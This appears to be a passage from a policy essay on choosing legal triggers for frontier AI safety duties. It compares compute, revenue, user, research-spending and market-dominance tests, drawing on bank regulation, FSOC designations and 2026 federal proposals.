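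Even for these harms, a count of users works better than a finding of dominance. Suppose an assistant has 60 percent of a market with 5 million users, and the market grows to 100 million while the assistant's share falls to 30 percent. The assistant now has 30 million users instead of 3 million, so a fault would affect ten times as many people. Yet under EU law, the company would have gone from being presumed dominant to having a share at which dominance is generally unlikely.

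## Combining triggers and choosing who applies them

Tests based on compute, user counts, revenue, research spending or dominance each miss some developers who could cause a catastrophe, so a legislature may want to use more than one. It would then have to decide how to combine the tests and which authority applies them.

### Four ways to join tests

A law can cover only developers that meet both of two tests, as California's does with compute and revenue, or it can cover any developer that meets at least one. Suppose test A covers 80 percent of dangerous developers and 20 percent of harmless ones, and test B covers 70 percent and 30 percent. If their errors are independent, a law that requires both tests covers 56 percent of dangerous developers and 6 percent of harmless ones, while a law that accepts either covers 94 percent and 44 percent. Requiring both therefore suits heavy duties such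 as outside approval, while accepting either suits light ones such as incident reports.

In practice, the errors of combined triggers are seldom independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes covering a developer that has trained or begun training a model with 10^26 operations and has also spent $100 million on training in the past year. A run of that size costs about $140 million in chip rental alone, so almost every developer that has just finished one also meets the spending condition. The condition mainly excludes developers that are starting their first large run and those that trained a large model long ago and have since cut their spending.

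A law can also set a numerical threshold and allow adjustments in both directions, as the Digital Markets Act does. A firm above the threshold can rebut the presumption that it is covered, and the regulator can designate a firm below it. Toner and Fist similarly distinguish between a broad definition with exemptions and a narrow definition with additions. Their example of the broad approach is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which exposes many websites to liability but protects those that remove infringing material when notified.

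Rebuttal corrects mistakes more reliably than designation does. A developer that the law covers by mistake knows its own model and has a strong incentive to produce the evidence. When a dangerous developer falls below the threshold, the regulator may not know that its model exists, and the developer has every reason to stay quiet. If missing a dangerous developer is the worse error, it seems better to set the threshold low and allow rebuttals than to set it high and rely on designation.

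### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators combine several measures into one score. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, uses it to find the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives a weight of 20 percent to each of five categories:

- size
- activity across borders
- interconnectedness, such as loans to and from other financial firms
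- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace the bank's services
- complexity.

For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of the world's large banks, multiplied by 10,000:

score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount / the total for the sample).

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's payments scores 300 for payments. The committee averages the indicators within each category, giving less weight to two of the substitutability indicators, and then averages the five categories. A bank whose overall score reaches 130 must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, lists five levels of extra capital, from 1 percent of risk-weighted assets at a score of 130 to 3.5 percent at 530.

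Substitutability is the category closest to market power. In 2013 the committee found that this category was raising the scores of banks that dominated payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities more than it had intended, so it capped the category at 500. Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 100 each for interconnectedness and complexity, and 1,200 for substitutability. The cap lowers its average score from 380 to 240 and its extra capital requirement from 2 to 1.5 percent.

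The cap also limits substitutability to adding at most 100 points to the average, which is below the cutoff of 130. A bank that dominates one service and is negligible in everything else therefore cannot qualify on its score. In bank regulation, something like dominance counts toward extra duties but is not enough to trigger them. It is also not necessary, because a bank can reach the cutoff with an average share of only 1.3 percent.

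Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cutoff, though the committee expects this to be rare. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a lighter requirement than a heavier one. A similar rule might be useful in an international AI regime, since governments may try to protect their own leading developers.

The graded steps give even banks far above the cutoff a reason to lower their scores. BIS reports that the average score of designated banks has fallen since 2013, while the average for other banks has risen. This is consistent with the incentive working, but other rules and market changes may have contributed.

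### What an AI version would score

An AI score could replace the banking categories with dangerous capability, training resources, number of users, connections to other companies' systems, and the difficulty of replacing the model. Testers would have to grade capability on a scale, because an ability such as designing a pathogen can't be measured as a share of a world total.

Suppose each category is scored from 0 to 100 and the law applies to developers that average at least 50. A developer with a popular but unremarkable model scores 30 for capability, 70 for resources, 90 for users and 80 for each of the other two categories. Its average is 70, so the law covers it. A laboratory with the most dangerous model in the world but no customers scores 100 for capability, 70 for resources and 0 for the other three, so its average is 34 and the law does not cover it.

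An average makes sense for banks because size, connections and irreplaceability all add to the damage when a bank fails. Creating a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack may take only one capable model. In an AI score, a high grade for dangerous capability should therefore trigger the catastrophic-risk duties on its own, and the average should be kept for harms that grow with dependence.

The Basel Committee also measures how much harm a bank's failure would do and leaves out how likely the failure is. Under the same approach, an AI developer with a dangerous model would bear the duties even if its safeguards were excellent. That seems right, since the duties are partly meant to keep those safeguards in place.

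### Why no American non-bank firm still has the status

The United States has tried designating large financial firms other than banks case by case. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, the council can place such a firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's distress, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability (Federal Register, 2026).

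The council designated four firms in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. None is still designated, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026).

FSOC rescinded GE Capital's designation in June 2016 because the company had become less dangerous. It had cut its assets by more than half, reduced its short-term borrowing and loosened its ties to other large financial firms. This is a good result for a law meant to reduce risk.

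MetLife challenged its designation in court, arguing that the council had relied on guesswork and applied banking standards to an insurer. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for MetLife in March 2016 (Courthouse News, *MetLife Escapes 'Too Big to Fail' Designation*). The council's guidance listed six factors, some for assessing the harm a firm's collapse would do and the rest for assessing how vulnerable the firm was to collapse. In its decision on MetLife, the council used all six to assess harm, but denied that it had changed its approach. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal after the administration changed.

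The guidance has since changed with the politics. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the 2012 version prompted a complaint about competition, because a firm outside the regime could sell the same products without the added costs. The 2019 version told the council to regulate risky activities across the industry first, and to designate a firm only if that failed and the benefits justified the costs. The council removed these conditions in 2023 and proposed to restore them in March 2026. The proposal would also require the council to assess how likely a firm was to get into trouble, and the firm would normally have 180 days to fix the problem before a full investigation. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other groups, objects that this would make risky firms harder to designate. The guidance was not yet final in July, according to FSOC (2026).

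An AI regulator with the same power would face the same complaints, especially from a developer whose rival had an equally capable model and no duties. It could reduce the legal risk by publishing its criteria, following them and estimating the cost of each designation, but these steps would not protect it from a new government that wanted no developers designated. Allowing 180 days to fix problems would also be slow for AI, because at the 2025 pace of one major American model every 40 days, developers would release four or five in that time.

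### Nine developers and five tests

Comparing the tests requires an assumption about which developers are dangerous. Here, a developer is assumed to pose catastrophic risk if its best model, released or not, is at most six months behind the best public one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualify easily. Moonshot AI and Amazon also qualify, because their open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, were less than six months behind on Raschka's measure. The list below also includes SpaceXAI and Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no product, assuming they have or will soon have such models.

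Aramco and Inflection had each trained a model using more than 10^25 operations by mid-2025. They serve as harmless cases, assuming neither is near the frontier now.

The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, and the revenue threshold is $500 million for the whole group in 2025. The research threshold is $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI. The user threshold is a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people a month, based on the proportion used in the EU's Digital Services Act. The dominance test requires the developer to be dominant in a market for AI products. The entries are judgments based on public information.

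| Developer | Compute | Users | Revenue | Research spending | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Probably caught |
| Anthropic | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught only if coding is a market |
| Google | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| SpaceXAI | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Amazon | Unknown | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
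| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Missed | Probably missed | Unknown | Missed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Missed | Missed | Probably caught | Missed |
| Aramco (harmless) | Left out | Left out | False alarm | Left out | Left out |
| Inflection (harmless) | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| **Misses, out of 7** | 0 to 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 5 to 6 |
| **False alarms, out of 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

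Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Spending that evenly over five years would come to $1.4 billion a year, which is above the research threshold. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken a substantial stake and that the laboratory expected ten times as much compute within 12 months.

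Research spending does best in the table, though partly because the list contains few small developers. Compute may do equally well, but three of its entries are unknown because outsiders have so little information. A regulator with the power to ask for training records could fill them in within days. Revenue does worse than the table suggests, because on its own it would also cover thousands of large companies that train no AI models.

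Combining triggers changes the number of misses and false alarms. California's rule, which requires both compute and revenue, misses Moonshot AI, Safe Superintelligence and perhaps Amazon, with no false alarms. A law that covered any developer above either the compute or the research threshold would miss at most one developer, Moonshot AI. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would make the law more likely to cover Moonshot AI, but the law would also cover Aramco and Inflection unless they rebutted the presumption.

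Adding a dominance test to a compute trigger does not help. A law that required both would miss five or six of the seven developers. Accepting either would add no developers, because the compute trigger already covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as dangerous, California's rule would have no misses and one or two false alarms, SpaceXAI and perhaps Amazon. A dominance test would be more precise, with no false alarms, but it would still miss Google, and probably Anthropic too.

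### What a dominance finding costs a developer

A developer that passes a compute threshold takes on only the safety duties, while one that an authority finds dominant also has to worry about competition law. The dominant developer would face more legal risk if it sold subscriptions below cost, offered loyalty discounts or signed exclusive contracts, as growing AI companies might want to do. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for abusing a dominant position.

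Customers and rivals can sue as well. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a price-comparison service, over the kind of conduct at issue in the Google Shopping case. In the United States, a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers three times its loss. A finding of dominance would give claimants a market definition, market shares and an official conclusion to use in such a case, but it would not decide the case because dominance alone does not establish an abuse.

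This gives the developer a much stronger reason to contest the finding. Suppose the safety duties would cost it $100 million over five years, and the finding would add 5 percentage points to its chance of losing a $10 billion damages claim, an expected cost of $500 million. The developer could then justify spending up to $600 million to avoid the finding, six times as much as if only the safety duties were at stake. The regulator would have to spend time litigating a question that has little to do with whether the model is safe.

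A legislature could reduce the problem by stating that the finding has no effect outside the safety law. Similarly, under EU telecoms law, an operator that a regulator finds to have significant market power is not automatically dominant under Article 102. Such a statement would limit the finding's legal force, but claimants could still use the public reasoning and would know what evidence to ask for.

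Dominance can also make it legally harder for a company to act on safety. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns had tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, claiming they were dangerous. The EU's General Court said that a dominant firm should leave it to public authorities to remove dangerous products. A court could say the same to a dominant AI developer that refused to let a rival's agents connect to its model, citing the risk of a cyberattack. The developer would be better protected if a specific legal duty required it to restrict access than if it acted on its own judgment.

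### A competition authority or a safety agency

A competition authority can compel companies to hand over sales records and internal documents, and it employs economists who know how to define a market, but it has no particular ability to judge whether a model can guide someone through a virology procedure. An AI safety agency could test for that, but it would have to hire or borrow economists to establish dominance, and it might lose court cases while it built that expertise.

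Their aims can also conflict. A competition authority wants rivals to release better products sooner. A safety agency may sometimes want them all to wait, and might welcome a joint pause that the competition authority would investigate.

In finance, FSOC decides which non-bank firms are covered, and the Federal Reserve sets their rules and supervises them. AI regulation could divide the work the same way, with a competition authority deciding whether a developer is dominant and a safety agency deciding its extra safety duties. But the safety agency could not act until the competition authority had decided. With a compute or spending trigger, one agency can do both jobs, because checking a number does not require a separate institution.

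One weakness of a specialized agency is that it would need people who had worked at the leading laboratories, because hardly anyone else has the expertise (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for staff who move between the agency and the laboratories. A competition authority may be harder for any one industry to capture because it deals with many, though a large developer can afford the best economists when dealing with either regulator.

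### The 2026 proposals for a federal definition

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with companies. Models with the same capabilities would then have the same duties, however their developers trained them.

However, a developer can apply such a definition only after testing the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore keeps compute as the first filter and bases precautions on test results. It also uses direct estimates of risk, which should help regulators choose the test results that matter but are still too unreliable to decide cases.

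Suppose society will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack, and experts expect 20 serious attempts a year. The model can then add at most about 0.0005 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. Regulators would have to work out which score on a laboratory test corresponds to that increase. Nobody can measure an effect so small, which is why Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to inform the capability threshold but not to set it mechanically.

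Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar sequence over time. Its law would start with the compute and spending thresholds, require the regulator to review the compute figure on a fixed schedule, and move to a definition based on capabilities once CAISI can help write a workable one. A standing team of examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each covered developer. The duties would also apply to models that developers use internally. This seems the strongest of the current proposals on coverage, because it would work from the first day and allows for the compute figure becoming outdated.

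OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on the three state laws and require CAISI to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before release, but it gives no number or test for identifying those models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Eight days later, Anthropic published a different plan, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

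Khan finds that the missing threshold matters for competition as well as safety. A start-up would face audits and evaluations on reaching the frontier, and whether that burden is fair depends on where the threshold is set and who bears it. OpenAI wants federal law to replace the state laws, and Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, neither set of rules would operate. Definitions can take a long time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had no final definition of a reportable incident.

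Khan's most useful point for choosing a trigger is that a company that helps design the test for dangerous capability also helps decide whether it is covered. OpenAI's proposal would allow this, because it would have CAISI develop its measurements with the developers. Compute and spending thresholds are cruder, but a developer cannot easily influence what they measure. None of these proposals uses market power as a trigger.

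### A narrower role for dominance

Dominance is a much better trigger for duties to keep a model available. If hospitals, banks and government offices could not quickly replace a developer's model, the public would have an interest in keeping it running, even if it posed no catastrophic risk. The law could require the developer to give a year's notice before withdrawing the model, help customers move their data, report outages, and keep a tested backup. A finding of dominance would trigger these duties, as it triggers access duties in telecoms, and they would end when customers had real alternatives.

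The continuity duties would also support the catastrophic-risk duties, because a regulator could shut down a dangerous model sooner if the hospitals using it had a tested backup. The law would have to exempt emergencies from the notice period, or the two sets of duties would conflict.

A slow dominance finding does less harm here. If an authority found a developer dominant a year late, the developer would have had weaker backup plans for that year. A year's delay in applying catastrophic-risk duties could let a developer release several versions of a dangerous model without anyone checking them. Compute or research spending would trigger those duties, whatever happened in the dominance case.

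Even for dependence, though, the law may not need a full dominance test. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial regulators named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. They looked at how far important financial firms relied on each supplier and how easily those firms could replace it, and didn't have to define a market or find anyone dominant. The same approach could cover a small company whose model ran a region's ambulance dispatch, even though the company's share of any ordinary AI market would be tiny. It could also leave out a popular chatbot whose users could switch to another in minutes.
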